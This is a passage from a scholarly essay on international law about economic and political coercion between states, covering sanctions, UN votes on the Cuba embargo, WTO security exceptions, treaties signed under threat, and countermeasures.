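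Qatar used its wealth to adapt, and the coalition eventually gave up. Milanovic insists that the law should still treat Qatar like a weaker state that could not have held out. That is fair, but judging severity requires some attention to the target, because closing a border does less harm to a country with five other neighbours. The best test may be what harm the coalition could reasonably have expected when it acted, regardless of how well Qatar coped afterwards.

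Helal's test would give much the same result as the rights-based test, except that if the flight bans or the expulsions were unlawful, ending trade would become part of the same composite breach even if it was lawful by itself. If every measure was lawful, there would be no intervention under his theory. That is hard to accept when the demands included closing a television network and choosing different allies, since the rule is meant to protect exactly these kinds of decision.

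### A cyber operation against an election

Suppose that hackers working for one government secretly alter the vote count in another country, making the losing candidate president, and never make a demand. The extortion model does not apply, because the state received no threat to give in to. The control model applies easily, because the hackers prevented the voters' choice from taking effect. States seem to agree that this would be unlawful intervention, since many of those that have published views on cyber operations give election interference as an example. The United States said in 2021 that manipulating another country's election results would be "a clear violation" of the rule.

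Helal reaches the same result in another way. In his view, a cyberattack that interferes in the reserved domain without causing physical damage violates both sovereignty and non-intervention. But he also describes coercion as a bargaining strategy that states use to change their adversaries' behaviour, and a secret fraud involves no bargaining. The control model better explains why such an operation is coercive.

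The two theories are harder to apply if the hackers don't change any votes. If they only copy a political party's emails, Helal considers this a violation of sovereignty but not intervention. If they spread false stories through accounts made to look like those of local voters, he calls it coercion, because the foreign state is hiding its identity and spreading misinformation. He regards propaganda as lawful if the state does not conceal that it is the source.

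This line is fairly easy to apply, but it is not obvious why a lie told under a false name should be coercive when the same lie from a foreign ministry is not. One reason is that voters can discount a foreign government's claims if they know who is making them. The control model has difficulty treating the false-name lie as coercive, because officials still count the votes correctly and citizens still vote as they wish, though partly on the basis of lies. It would stretch the word "control" to say that every such campaign deprives the country of control over its election. A campaign that sent thousands of voters to the wrong polling stations would come much closer to doing so.

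The hackers might also use their access for extortion, threatening to erase the electoral roll a week before the vote unless the government left a military alliance. Both theories would treat this as coercion, because the threatened attack would be unlawful and the choice of allies belongs to the reserved domain.

### Can a lawful act coerce?

The severity test would forbid some pressure that no other rule forbids. The argument for it has six steps:

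1. The rule of non-intervention protects a state's freedom to decide matters in its reserved domain.
2. A threat of severe harm, made in order to change such a decision, infringes that freedom even if the state can still refuse.
3. The severity of a harm does not depend on whether inflicting it is otherwise lawful.
4. A threat to do something lawful can therefore infringe the freedom that the rule protects.
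5. One rule of international law can forbid what the others allow.
6. A threat to do something lawful can therefore be unlawful intervention.

The first step is uncontroversial. The third is hard to deny, because a town without gas in January is just as cold whether the supplier broke its contract or let it expire. The Court supported the fifth step in another case, where it said that an act may be "perfectly lawful under one body of legal rules and unlawful under another". Milanovic compares this to blackmail, where domestic law already punishes threats to do something lawful.

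Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Everyone accepts it for armed force, since Russia was coercing Ukraine in 2022 even though Ukraine was able to refuse its demands. For economic harm, a critic can reply that the rule protects states only from pressure that violates their rights. No country has a right to another's trade unless a treaty gives it one, so a country that loses that trade has lost nothing it was legally entitled to. The lawyer Antonios Tzanakopoulos therefore argues that lawful acts can never amount to economic coercion. The dispute is again about the baseline, because critics measure the loss against what the law guarantees, while supporters of the severity test measure it against what the target had before.

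Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that international law could forbid such threats. Showing that custom does forbid them requires evidence of what states do and believe, and much of that evidence suggests that it does not. The Court did not condemn the measures against Nicaragua, and even the General Assembly's yearly resolutions against the American embargo on Cuba do not call it intervention.

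Critics also object that the argument would condemn ordinary diplomacy. Every NATO member has to agree before a new country can join, and in 2022 and 2023 Turkey made its agreement to Sweden's membership depend on a series of demands, including that Sweden and Finland hand over as many as 130 people whom it called terrorists. Sweden had discretion over extradition, so the demand concerned its reserved domain. Turkey was threatening to withhold a vote it was free to withhold. If this was coercion, so is much of ordinary negotiation over trade or membership in international organisations.

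Supporters of the severity test can answer that Sweden would only have stayed outside NATO, where it had been since the alliance began. That would have been disappointing and perhaps dangerous, but Turkey was not proposing to take away anything Sweden already had. This answer is weaker for a country that has relied on another's market for decades. Its government would suffer a severe loss if the other country refused to renew a trade agreement, yet the right to let agreements expire is part of any negotiation.

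Domestic law also protects ordinary bargaining by making the legality of a threat depend on how it relates to the demand. A union leader who threatens a strike to win higher pay for the workers is bargaining, but he may be committing a crime if he threatens one to get money for himself. German law makes a threat of serious harm unlawful only if it is "reprehensible" in view of its aim. In 1972 the lawyer Derek Bowett similarly suggested that an improper purpose could turn a state's otherwise lawful economic measures into coercion.

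The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide which purposes are improper, and even judges with the authority to do so are cautious. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court refused to treat lawful commercial pressure as duress merely because it was morally unacceptable. In 2023 it ruled on loans that Ukraine said it had taken under Russian pressure. It held that economic measures by one state against another cannot be duress under English law, partly because states have used them "since classical times". But it ordered a trial of Ukraine's claim that Russia had threatened force.

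Helal's composite breach is the safest exception, because it prohibits lawful measures only when a state combines them with unlawful ones. A slightly wider rule would also forbid a lawful threat if the harm was severe and the demand was unrelated to the cooperation the state was threatening to end. This would still leave room for diplomacy. A gas supplier could refuse to renew a contract unless its neighbour paid the market price, but it could not threaten to cut the supply in midwinter to make the neighbour close a newspaper. States have not accepted such a rule, and those that most often use economic pressure have little reason to.

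## Sanctions and trade pressure in state practice

The Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 forbade states to coerce one another by economic means but did not define "coerce". What governments have done since then has not settled the meaning. A large majority of states votes against sanctions at the United Nations almost every year, while the United States, the European Union and others impose them and claim a right to do so.

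### The Arab oil embargo

The first big test came in 1973. On 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in territory Israel had occupied since 1967. Eleven days later Arab oil ministers agreed on monthly production cuts, and Arab producers soon stopped selling oil to the United States, which was sending Israel weapons, and to the Netherlands. They treated other buyers according to each country's policy on the conflict. By January 1974 the official price of Gulf oil had roughly quadrupled, which also hurt poor importers uninvolved in the conflict, such as India.

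In November 1973 the European Community and Japan called on Israel to end its occupation, and the Arab oil producers eased their supply cuts for Japan and most of the Community. Most of the producers lifted their embargo on the United States in March 1974. By then Israel had agreed to pull back from the Suez Canal but still held most of the occupied land.

In *The Arab Oil Weapon*, the American law professors Paust and Blaustein argued that the embargo was illegal. They described the October attack and the embargo as two forms of Arab coercion, and pointed out that the embargo was aimed both at countries that supported Israel and at those that merely failed to support the Arabs. This last point is the strongest part of their case, because a country's foreign policy normally belongs to its reserved domain, and Japan was not occupying anyone's territory.

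The Egyptian lawyer Ibrahim Shihata (1975) argued in *The Case for the Arab Oil Embargo* that the embargo promoted the rule of law at a time when international organisations had failed to apply the law to the Middle East. In his view, Egypt and Syria had tried peaceful methods for more than six years to recover land that was legally theirs. If he was right about the occupation, Israel was not legally free to decide whether to withdraw, so pressing it to do so was not intervention. Milanovic's argument about sanctions on Russia has the same structure. Shihata's argument is weaker for pressure on third countries, unless they had a legal duty to stop helping Israel.

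Other lawyers doubted that any rule forbade such pressure. A self-described sceptic accused Paust and Blaustein of "presumptive rationalization" in *Re "The Arab Oil Weapon"*, a letter to the journal that had published the original article. The American government was also badly placed to complain, because the United States has imposed more oil embargoes than any other country, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The oil weapon* (2005). These included one on Japan before the Second World War and one on the Soviet Union in the 1960s.

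### The Charter of 1974

In December 1974 the General Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which developing countries had promoted as part of a campaign for a fairer world economy. Article 32 prohibits states from using economic, political or other measures to coerce another state "to obtain from it the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights". It omits the 1970 declaration's further requirement that the coercing state seek advantages, so its wording covers more conduct.

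The Assembly adopted the Charter by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against it. They objected mainly to a different article, on compensation for nationalised foreign property, so the vote is an unreliable measure of states' views on economic coercion. Most Arab oil producers voted for the Charter nine months after lifting their embargo on the United States.

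*The Developed/Developing Divide on Unilateral Coercive Measures* (Hofer, 2017) reports the lawyer Omer Elagab's view that Article 32 of the Charter expresses an "ideal" and does not legally prohibit anything. A few years after the Charter was adopted, two American oil companies took Libya to arbitration for nationalising their concessions, and the sole arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, had to assess the Charter's legal force. He looked at the type of resolution, the circumstances of the vote and the content of each provision. He held that a resolution can count as law only if the majority behind it includes different groups of states. Most industrial countries, whose companies and investments the Charter was meant to regulate, were not part of its majority.

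A more specific declaration in 1981 listed using foreign aid to exert political pressure among the acts that the principle of non-intervention forbids, but 22 states voted against it.

### The yearly votes

Two series of UN General Assembly resolutions condemn what the UN calls unilateral coercive measures, or sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, has introduced a resolution on the measures' effect on human rights every year since 1996. The Assembly also votes every two years on a resolution about economic coercion of developing countries. A separate resolution calls on the United States to end the embargo it has imposed on Cuba since the early 1960s.

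| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and coercive measures, 1996 | 57 | 45 | 59 |
| The same, in a typical year by 2017 | about 130 | about 50 | few |
| Coercion of developing countries, in a typical year by 2017 | about 130 | 2 | about 50 |
| Cuba, 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 |
| Cuba, 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
| Cuba, 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

For years the Cuba resolution had wider support than the general resolutions ever did, because European governments voted for it too. They objected especially to American penalties on foreign companies, so they could support the resolution without giving up their own sanctions. In 2025, according to the United Nations, Argentina, Hungary, North Macedonia, Paraguay and Ukraine joined the United States and Israel in voting against it.

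The vote on 28 October 2026 gave Cuba its weakest support since 1995, according to The Straits Times' *Cuba wins UN vote against US embargo with weakest backing* (2026). Colombia, Ecuador and Costa Rica voted against the resolution, and Diario Correo's *ONU vuelve a rechazar el embargo a Cuba* lists Peru, Chile and Honduras among the abstentions. Twenty-one countries did not vote.

The loss of 57 votes in two years does not show that those governments changed their minds about the law. Chile and Peru cited the human rights situation in Cuba as their reason for abstaining, according to UA.News' *UN General Assembly calls on US to lift Cuba embargo* (2026). Cuba also accused the United States of pressuring governments before the vote. If that is true, the lost votes are poor evidence of what those governments think the law is. The earlier majorities also need to be read with caution, since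 governments could have voted for Cuba out of sympathy with a small country or irritation with Washington.

Cuba calls the American measures a blockade. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, replied that there was "no ring of US Navy warships around Cuba" and that its ports were open. The measures would count as aggression under the Assembly's 1974 definition only if they were a blockade.

### Why large majorities have not made a ban

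In 2015 Idriss Jazairy, the UN's special rapporteur on unilateral coercive measures, asked whether the General Assembly's many resolutions against such measures might be a sign of an emerging rule of customary law. The argument for such a rule is that about two thirds of the world's governments have told the Assembly for decades that these measures violate international law.

Hofer concludes that no ban is emerging. The International Court of Justice judges a resolution's value as evidence of customary law by its content, the conditions of its adoption and whether states accept it as law. Although the votes are repeated every year, states remain divided. The countries that impose most sanctions vote against the human rights resolution. The European states abstain on the other general resolution, but this hardly signals agreement, since they regularly adopt new sanctions.

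The wording of the resolutions is a further obstacle. The human rights resolution urges states to stop using unilateral measures "not in accordance with international law", so a government that considers its own sanctions lawful can say it already complies. The resolutions also rely on broad principles such as sovereign equality and non-intervention, so it is unclear whether a ban would cover an arms embargo, a frozen bank account or the end of an aid programme.

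The General Assembly has itself asked governments to impose sanctions. In 1962, for example, it called on members to boycott South African goods because of apartheid. This appears to contradict its resolutions condemning sanctions, but Barber (2021), in *An Exploration of the General Assembly's Troubled Relationship with Unilateral Sanctions*, argues that the Assembly's position is closer to customary law than people often suppose. On this reading, the resolutions condemn only sanctions that break some other rule, and the boycott of South Africa did not. This makes the Assembly's record consistent, but it also means the resolutions add little to existing law.

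Custom also requires practice, which supports the majority's position less strongly than its votes do. A country that never imposes sanctions may think them illegal, or may have nothing that others need. Some members of the majority also use economic pressure when they can. China restricted imports of Australian wine and barley in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, although Chinese officials gave other reasons. African regional organisations also impose sanctions, but mostly on their own members, who accepted that possibility when they joined.

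Governments that impose sanctions defend them openly. The United States has told the Assembly that the resolutions challenge "the sovereign right of States to conduct their economic relations freely". The European Union is more cautious, and since 2007 has called unilateral measures "admissible in certain circumstances", for example to fight terrorism or to uphold human rights and democracy. Opinio Juris' *Unilateral and Extraterritorial Sanctions Symposium* (2022) supports part of this position, on the ground that sovereignty does not leave a state free to violate fundamental human rights. Developing countries answer that powerful states use human rights as a pretext.

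Antonios Tzanakopoulos took the sceptical position furthest in a 2015 article. He distinguishes coercion from pressure or inducement and, according to Hofer, concludes that illegal economic coercion barely exists in current international law. This is probably close to the truth as a description of customary law. The 1986 Nicaragua judgment supports it, and in 1993 a UN-convened expert group found "no clear consensus" on when coercive economic measures are improper. But the votes show that most governments reject a general freedom to coerce, so it would go too far to say that states have agreed to permit whatever they have not prohibited.

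### Trade treaties and their security exceptions

The firmest limits on sanctions come from treaties. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to keep tariffs within agreed ceilings, to treat one another's goods equally and, in general, not to ban imports or exports. A trade embargo against another member breaks these promises unless an exception applies. The equivalent rules in force in 1973 did not bind Saudi Arabia, the largest Arab oil producer, which joined the WTO only in 2005.

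The main security exception in WTO rules lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The United States argues that the words "it considers", which were missing from its treaty with Nicaragua, make each government the judge of its own security. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought over Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia. It held that a panel can decide whether an emergency exists, and that the measures must have some plausible connection with it. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

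In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' argument that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the appeals because the United States had been blocking the appointment of its members, so the panel rulings never became binding. A large economy can ignore such a ruling more easily than a small one, but the complaining states still have a reasoned finding that the tariffs broke the rules.

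Another limit of this route is that WTO panels can decide only whether a measure is compatible with trade rules, not whether it violates non-intervention (Fernández Pons 2024). After Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name in 2021, Lithuanian companies reported that Chinese customs had stopped clearing their goods. A panel could have examined whether China had blocked imports, but not whether China was wrong to punish Lithuania for its policy on Taiwan. The European Union suspended its WTO complaint in 2024, before any ruling.

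### Companies in third countries

When the United States forbids American companies to trade with Cuba, it is regulating people who are clearly under its authority. Penalties on a Spanish hotel chain for doing business there are harder to justify, because international law normally requires a link between a state and the conduct it regulates, such as territory or the nationality of the people involved. Spain has both links to the chain's head office, and the United States may have neither.

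The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 brought this dispute into the open by letting Americans whose property Cuba confiscated sue foreign companies that use it. The European Union answered with a regulation that forbids European companies to comply with the act and several other American sanctions laws. A company that trades with both sides may then break one law by obeying the other. In 2026 the Assembly reopened its debate on Cuba after new American measures. The United Nations' *General Assembly Resumes Debate on Ending Cuban Embargo* reports that Cuba regarded the measures' extraterritorial reach as extreme.

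Foreign conduct sometimes has a link to the sanctioning state's territory that is easy to overlook. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The payments were in dollars and passed through banks in New York, so part of the conduct took place on American territory. The United States can also refuse to do business with a foreign company, which does not require claiming authority over it. A threat to exclude a bank from the American market may have the same effect as a fine, but a state usually has no duty to keep its market open. Lawyers disagree about whether limits on jurisdiction apply to that kind of threat.

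Franchini argues in *Extraterritorial Sanctions in Response to Global Security Challenges* that some extraterritorial sanctions may be lawful, including those that extend the territorial scope of measures the Security Council has already ordered. This argument does little to support US sanctions on Cuba, because the Council has never ordered any against it.

### Food and medicine

Most governments that impose broad sanctions exempt food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. The United States said in the Assembly's 2023 debate that its sanctions on Cuba do so, according to UN News (2023). In 2022 the Security Council created a general exemption for humanitarian work from the asset freezes it orders, but the exemption does not cover sanctions that states impose on their own. Human rights treaties might protect people in the target country, but governments disagree about whether those treaties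 give a state duties to people abroad whom it affects only through trade.

A treaty again provided the clearest limit. In 2018 the United States left the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and restored its sanctions. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 treaty of friendship. While the case was pending, the Court unanimously ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports of medicine, food and parts needed for the safety of civilian aircraft. The same day, the United States announced that it would end the treaty.

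An exemption may also fail in practice. A bank that earns a small fee on a shipment of insulin risks a very large fine if it misjudges the rules, so it may refuse to process the payment even though the sale is legal. The government imposing the sanctions can then truthfully say that medicine is exempt, while patients in the target country still cannot get it.

### How often sanctions work

The best-known study of how often sanctions succeed is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and, in the third edition (2007), Barbara Oegg. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got the result it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. In the third edition, 34% of 204 cases were successes. The rate was about 50% when governments sought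 modest policy changes and about 30% when they sought to change the target's regime.

In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the second edition. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, sanctions were threatened or imposed before the concession, and no other explanation was more credible. Only five cases met these criteria, about 4% of the 115. He attributed 18 of the other outcomes to the use of force. Of the rest, he found no real concession in eight, classed six as ordinary trade disputes, and judged the evidence inconclusive in three.

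Elliott replied that Pape expected sanctions to succeed alone, although governments usually combine them with other pressure. Much of the gap between 34% and 4% comes from this difference in what counts as success. Pape's stricter test is reasonable for asking whether sanctions can replace war. The looser count is more useful for deciding whether sanctions add to the pressure on a government. As with threats of force, neither method can show what the target would have done without sanctions.

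### Why successful threats are easily missed

A threat of sanctions that works never has to be carried out, so a list of imposed sanctions omits it. Suppose governments threaten a hundred targets with sanctions. Forty give in at once. The other sixty resist and face sanctions, and twelve of those later give in. A researcher who studies only the imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 20%, although 52 of the hundred targets gave in. The governments that resist are also likely to be those that care most about the issue or can best withstand sanctions.

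A list of imposed measures can omit the threats that worked and record only those that failed, as two disputes from 2025 show. In January Colombia turned back American military aircraft carrying deported migrants. President Trump threatened tariffs of 25%, Colombia agreed within a day to accept the flights, and the tariffs never took effect. In July Trump threatened Brazil with a 50% tariff, partly because its courts were trying former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil refused, most of the tariff took effect in August, and the court convicted Bolsonaro in September.

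Hufbauer and his colleagues included threats in their definition of sanctions, but most of their cases are sanctions that governments imposed. In 2003 the political scientist Daniel Drezner tested the effect of this imbalance, using American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment. Many of these disputes ended at the threat stage, and those were more likely to bring concessions than disputes in which sanctions followed. A later dataset by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including several hundred in which the threat was never carried out.

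Even these datasets can include only reported threats. A minister may hint in private that a loan depends on a vote, and both governments may keep quiet, the threatened one to avoid looking weak and the other to avoid a complaint. A government may also quietly drop a private threat that failed, which can bias the data the other way. On balance, the published success rates for imposed sanctions probably understate how much economic pressure achieves, but nobody can say by how much.

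The missing cases also affect the law. Lawyers look for evidence of customary law in protests and official statements, and a government that gave in quietly has usually made neither. The cases they study are therefore mostly ones in which the target was in a position to resist or complain.

### Former defenders of economic pressure

Western governments resisted limits on economic pressure for decades, but they have begun to object to such pressure since China started using it too. *Two Approaches to Economic Coercion* (2024) traces this change. At their 2023 summit in Hiroshima, the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, complained of a "disturbing rise" in economic coercion that exploited other countries' "vulnerabilities and dependencies". Developing countries had made much the same complaint in the 1960s.

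The European Union has gone furthest in opposing economic coercion. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a regulation against it and took the position that it may violate international law. Leiden Law Blog's *The EU’s Anti-Coercion Instrument* calls the proposal groundbreaking and names China, Russia and the United States among the countries that had pressured the Union.

American policy has made it harder to separate sanctions from trade policy. Whyte, in *Full-spectrum economic coercion*, observes that Trump's second-term tariffs blur the line between economic and political demands. In the 1960s, Western delegates argued against any rule on economic coercion because that line was hard to draw. Chachko and Newman (2025), in *Building norms of economic coercion*, find that law and legal institutions have still not produced clear guidelines for using economic coercion.

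Western governments could rely on Milanovic's distinction, since their sanctions on Russia respond to an illegal war, whereas China punished Lithuania for a choice Lithuania was entitled to make. But under that distinction, an American tariff meant to stop a trial in Brazil would also be illegitimate, and European governments would have to show which legal obligation each of their own sanctions enforces. Sanctions that promote democracy or good governance in general would often fail that test.

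## What can be done about unlawful pressure

If an unlawful threat of force produced a treaty, the law of treaties makes it void, which helps a state that has already given in. Usually no court can order unlawful pressure to stop, but a state that is still resisting may, under strict conditions, break some of its own obligations towards the state pressing it. The European Union has also written a procedure for answering economic pressure, but by mid-November 2026 it had never used it.

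### Treaties signed under threat

Before the First World War, a treaty was binding even if one side had signed it under threat of invasion. The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui thought peace depended on this, because a victor who could not trust the loser's promises would have no reason to stop fighting before the loser was destroyed. European powers also relied on the rule when they sent warships to China to demand ports and trading privileges.

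The rule became hard to defend once the Pact of Paris had outlawed war in 1928. In 1931 Japan occupied Manchuria and then set up a puppet state there. The United States refused to recognise any change in legal rights resulting from a breach of the pact, and in 1932 the Assembly of the League of Nations told its members not to recognise treaties made by such means. The Munich Agreement of 1938 discredited the argument that signing spares the weaker side something worse. Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland, and German troops entered Prague less than six months later.

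The modern rule, Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, sets out three requirements. First, the pressure must involve armed force, since the Vienna conference declined to include economic pressure. Second, the force must be unlawful, so a country that has repelled an invader may make the invader accept terms, as long as it kept within the limits of self-defence. Third, the pressure must have caused the state to sign, so a treaty it would have signed anyway is still valid.

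The International Law Commission's experts disagreed about what should happen to a treaty obtained by coercion. Gerald Fitzmaurice and Humphrey Waldock wanted to let the coerced state choose whether to cancel it. The Commission agreed with Hersch Lauterpacht that the treaty should be void from the start. This is safer because a frightened government, or one that the aggressor has installed, might choose to keep the treaty. It also gives other states a reason not to recognise what the aggressor gained.

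Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if another state obtained it through acts or threats against the representative who negotiated or signed for it. In March 1939 Hitler and Göring kept the elderly Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, in Berlin through the night until he signed his country over to Germany. Their threat to bomb Prague would now fall under Article 52, but the way they wore down a sick man is closer to Article 51.

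Coercion under Article 51 doesn't have to involve armed force. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of threatening to ruin a negotiator's career by exposing a private indiscretion. A treaty is therefore void if one government got it by blackmailing the other's trade minister over an affair, but not if it got the same treaty by threatening an embargo that would put half the country out of work. The usual justification rests on a real difference. A blackmailed minister is protecting himself and no longer speaks for the state, whereas a government facing an embargo is still choosing what it thinks best for the country.

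### Iceland's plea in 1972

The main judicial statement on Article 52 is the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973). In 1958 Iceland claimed an exclusive fishing zone of 12 nautical miles, and the Royal Navy protected British trawlers that kept fishing inside it. The two governments settled the dispute in March 1961 by an exchange of notes. Britain stopped objecting to the 12-mile zone, and Iceland agreed that either side could take a dispute about any further extension to the Court.

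When Iceland announced a 50-mile zone, Britain took the dispute to the Court, but Iceland refused to appear. Its foreign minister wrote that the 1961 notes were exchanged in "extremely difficult circumstances", when the Royal Navy had been using force to oppose the 12-mile limit.

The Court treated this as a possible "veiled charge of duress". It accepted that an agreement concluded under the threat or use of force is void under contemporary international law, although the Vienna Convention did not enter into force until 1980. But it refused to consider such a serious accusation on the basis of "a vague general charge unfortified by evidence". The negotiating record also counted against Iceland, whose delegation had proposed its own drafts of the clause on referring disputes to the Court and had held out for more than two months before accepting Britain's wording, "at the request of either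 party". Iceland itself then registered the notes with the United Nations.

The Court went too far in concluding that the two governments had negotiated on the basis of "perfect equality". The record shows that Iceland could bargain over the wording, but not that it felt free to refuse an agreement. The only dissenting judge, Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico, thought that the mere presence of a great power's navy could be enough pressure. Even so, the Court could hardly have accepted Iceland's plea. If a state could escape a treaty merely by alleging pressure, no agreement that ended a quarrel between unequal countries would be secure.

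Iceland eventually got its way by other means. It ignored the Court's 1974 judgment in Britain's favour, claimed a 200-mile fishing limit, broke off diplomatic relations and hinted that it might close an important NATO base. Britain gave in to the larger limit in 1976. Article 52 would not have helped Britain, because a threat to close a base is not a threat of force.

### Why states seldom use the rule

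A state that wants to rely on Article 52 has to prove what caused its government to agree to the treaty, which is hard because most treaties have several causes. It also needs a body to rule on its claim. Under the Vienna Convention, a party can take a dispute about a treaty that violates a peremptory norm to the International Court of Justice, but a dispute about coercion normally goes only to conciliation, which is not binding. Rasmussen notes that Article 52 does not make clear whether other states must wait for an authoritative ruling before they refuse to recognise the treaty.

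The state with the strongest case that a treaty was forced on it may be the least able to challenge the treaty. If the aggressor's army is still at the border, declaring the treaty void could restart the war. Once the aggressor has lost, its former victim rarely needs a legal argument. In 1973 West Germany and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to regard the Munich Agreement as void, nearly thirty years after Nazi Germany's defeat had made it irrelevant in practice.

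Rasmussen examined peace treaties since 1945 and found that they overwhelmingly comply with the rule. This may show that the rule discourages aggressors from demanding land by treaty. But an aggressor can also keep land without a treaty with its victim, as Russia has kept Crimea since 2014, so the small number of coerced treaties does not measure how much coercion there has been.

Approval by the UN Security Council complicates the matter further. The Council endorsed the agreements that Yugoslavia accepted under NATO's threat in October 1998, and in 2015 it endorsed the second Minsk agreement, which Ukraine had accepted after Russia's military intervention. Some scholars, including Rasmussen, think the Council can validate a coerced agreement afterwards, though Rasmussen accepts that it can never validate an annexation by force. Enrico Milano replies that nobody can revive a treaty that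 never had legal force. A less drastic explanation may be that the Council is using its own authority to order states to follow an agreement's terms, which it can do even if the threat that produced the agreement was illegal.

Rasmussen concludes that a treaty giving Ukrainian territory to Russia in return for peace would be void. Burlamaqui's objection applies here. If Ukraine cannot make a binding concession, Russia has less reason to stop fighting, and a Ukrainian government that wanted to give up territory to save lives could not make a legally secure deal. Rasmussen would keep the rule anyway, because aggressors who can turn conquests into legal title have more reason to start wars. He thinks a settlement is more likely to be lawful if a lasting ceasefire or the Council's approval comes first. A ceasefire can stop the killing without deciding who owns the land.

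### Answering one breach with another

A state under pressure may prefer to act before it has to sign anything. It is always free to use retorsion, which breaks no obligation. If it wants to suspend a treaty promise, it has to meet the conditions for countermeasures, which the International Law Commission set out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts generally treat them as a statement of customary law.

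Suppose a large country breaks a trade agreement by closing its border to a small neighbour's fruit, and demands that the neighbour shut down a newspaper. The neighbour has promised by treaty to let the large country's fishing boats into its waters and would like to suspend that promise. It would have to proceed as follows:

1. It must establish that the large country has actually broken an obligation. If it is wrong about this, its own suspension is illegal, even if it made the mistake in good faith.
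2. It must call on the large country to comply, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent steps to protect its rights before giving that notice.
3. It must aim at compliance and not at punishment. As far as possible, it should choose measures it can reverse, and it must end them when the large country complies.
4. Its response must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the breach was and what rights were at stake.
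5. It may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or lay hands on diplomats.

If the case reaches a court that can make binding decisions and the large country has stopped its illegal conduct, the neighbour must leave the rest of the dispute to the judges.

A proportionate response can be a different kind of act from the one that provoked it. For example, a state can suspend another's fishing rights in response to a ban on its fruit. The International Court of Justice applied the proportionality test strictly in 1997. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river's water into its own canal. The Court found this disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of a fair share of a river that belonged to both countries.

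The first condition is the main obstacle for victims of economic pressure. If the large country had let a trade agreement expire, the neighbour could not suspend the fishing treaty unless it showed that the pressure was unlawful intervention. Scholars disagree about when economic pressure meets that description. Otherwise, the neighbour could only withdraw benefits it had no legal duty to provide. A victim also needs something to withhold. A poor country that sells one crop and receives aid may have a perfect legal case but no means of hurting the state that wronged it.

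### Help from states that were not injured

One way to protect such a country would be to let other states take countermeasures on its behalf. The 2001 articles give that right only to the injured state. States owe some obligations, such as the duty not to commit aggression, to the whole international community, so any state may demand that a violation stop. The International Law Commission could not agree on whether a state making that demand may also break its own obligations to enforce it. Article 54 preserves the right of other states to take "lawful measures" but does not specify which measures are lawful.

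Some state practice supports allowing countermeasures by states that were not directly injured. In 1998 Britain banned flights by Yugoslavia's national airline because of the repression in Kosovo, without giving the notice that its aviation treaty required. In 2022 the European Union, the United States and others froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, though Russia had not invaded any of them. If the freeze breached Russia's immunity, which is disputed, the usual defence is that it was a countermeasure taken on behalf of Ukraine and to enforce a rule that protects all states.

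The International Court of Justice was less receptive in 1986, when it said that Nicaragua's alleged wrongs against El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica could have justified proportionate countermeasures by those countries, but not by the United States. Governments still disagree. In 2019 Estonia's president argued that states should be able to take collective countermeasures against cyber operations, while France said that international law does not allow such countermeasures.

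Banning outside help leaves weak states with a right they cannot use, but a general permission would let powerful states appoint themselves enforcers wherever it suited them. A middle course would follow the law on armed attack, under which allies may defend a victim only if it asks. Other states could be allowed to help only at the injured state's request, and only if all their measures together stay proportionate to the original injury. Without the second condition, ten states could each take a modest measure and together ruin the target.

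### Why a threat does not permit an armed reply

A state that receives an illegal threat of force may complain to the Security Council, take countermeasures, call on its allies and prepare its defences. It generally may not attack first. Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits threats of force, but, as Rasmussen notes, Article 51 permits self-defence only against an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice has held that some minor uses of force fall short of an armed attack, so a threat can hardly qualify.

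The gap between the two articles means that a state can suffer a clear violation and still have no right to respond with force. This protects peace but leaves the victim worse off. Many threats are bluffs or misunderstandings, and a government can withdraw a threat but cannot undo an air strike. If threats justified force, a careless speech could give another state legal grounds for war, and an aggressor could claim that its victim had threatened it first.

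Many states and lawyers allow an exception for self-defence against an imminent attack, and a threat can be part of the evidence that one is coming. An ultimatum that expires at midnight, with loaded bombers on the runway, is much stronger evidence than a vague warning. Others say a state must wait until the attack has begun. The exception is easy to abuse, as Russia showed in 2022 when it invoked self-defence to justify invading Ukraine, which had not attacked it.

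### The European Union's procedure

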